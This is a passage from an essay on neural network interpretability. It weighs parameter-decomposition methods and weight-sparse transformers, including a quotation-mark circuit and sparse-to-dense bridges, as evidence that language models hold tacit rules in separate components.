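The method can't prove that a network has separate mechanisms, though, because it assumes that a typical network doesn't use all of them on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models. If a network were organised like the coffee example, with overlapping connections and no common part, the procedure would still return a set of components, so we would have to check how many cases each one covered.

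Size is a more immediate limit. GPT-J, which many studies of stored facts use, is about 90 times as large as the decomposed model. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report that the decomposed model has 28 million parameters without its embeddings and that the most advanced models are several orders of magnitude larger. Nevertheless, the researchers who introduced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in a forum post describe the approach there as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about.

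Vigouroux and Sharkey propose a version that needs less computation because it decomposes only the parts a model needs for chosen inputs and leaves everything else in one large component. They used it to extract from a four-layer transformer a smaller model that handles only CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. This may be enough to study a single rule. Researchers could choose inputs that the rule covers, find the components the model needs for them, and test those components on other inputs.

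### Training with most weights at zero

Another way to get clearer components is to change how the network learns. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers that the AI company OpenAI trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Each unit has only a few connections, which makes it harder for one unit to serve many purposes.

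One task was to close a quoted string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit the researchers found, one signal indicates that a quotation mark is present and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the place where the model has to produce the closing one. This looks like a tacit rule in Davies's sense, because the same few parts should operate whatever text the marks enclose.

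To find the circuits, the researchers pruned everything that a task didn't require. The remaining circuit could still perform the task, so it was sufficient. When they ablated only the circuit, performance dropped severely, so it was also necessary. Davies's condition further requires checking whether the model's other behaviour survives this ablation. For instance, removing a circuit for quotation marks should not stop the model from closing brackets, unless the two tasks share a mechanism.

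On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with a similar loss. They are still approximations, since the researchers could make them more accurate by including more connections.

Sparse models have clearer circuits, but they are less capable than dense models of the same size. The comparison with dense models of similar loss therefore leaves out a practical disadvantage, which is that the sparse model has to be larger. Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse models offer a better balance between capability and clarity, but that keeping their circuits clear is hard beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

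*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* goes further and tries to explain weights one at a time. It reports that this works for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, a far larger fraction than in dense models. A single connection can then be a component processor, as in the direct network for the 125 strings. But this results from how the models learned, so we can't assume it holds for other models.

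### From sparse models to ordinary ones

A rule in a sparse model is evidence that a transformer can learn the rule from text and hold it in a few connections, but a dense model with the same behaviour may hold it differently. Networks with different attention layers learned to add by different procedures, and sparse and dense training differ at least as much. The sparse model may have the rule in a separate component because forcing weights to zero removes much of the overlap that makes rules hard to find in the dense models we want to understand.

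Gao and colleagues also made a first attempt to connect sparse and dense models. They took an existing dense model and trained a sparse one along with "bridges", which are linear mappings between the activities of corresponding layers in the two models. The training rewarded combinations of sparse and dense layers that still predicted text well. Suppose a researcher changed the sparse model's signal for single or double quotation marks and carried the change across a bridge. If this made the dense model produce the other mark, both models would represent the same distinction.

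This would be much better evidence than similar behaviour, particularly if it worked on text that the researchers hadn't used to train the bridges. But it would be evidence about the dense model's activity rather than its weights. The look-up network also responded correctly when we replaced B with D by a linear swap, although its weights had no component for either letter. To find out whether the dense model has the rule about quotation marks, researchers would have to decompose its own weights and see whether one component is important every time the model closes a quotation, whichever mark opened it.
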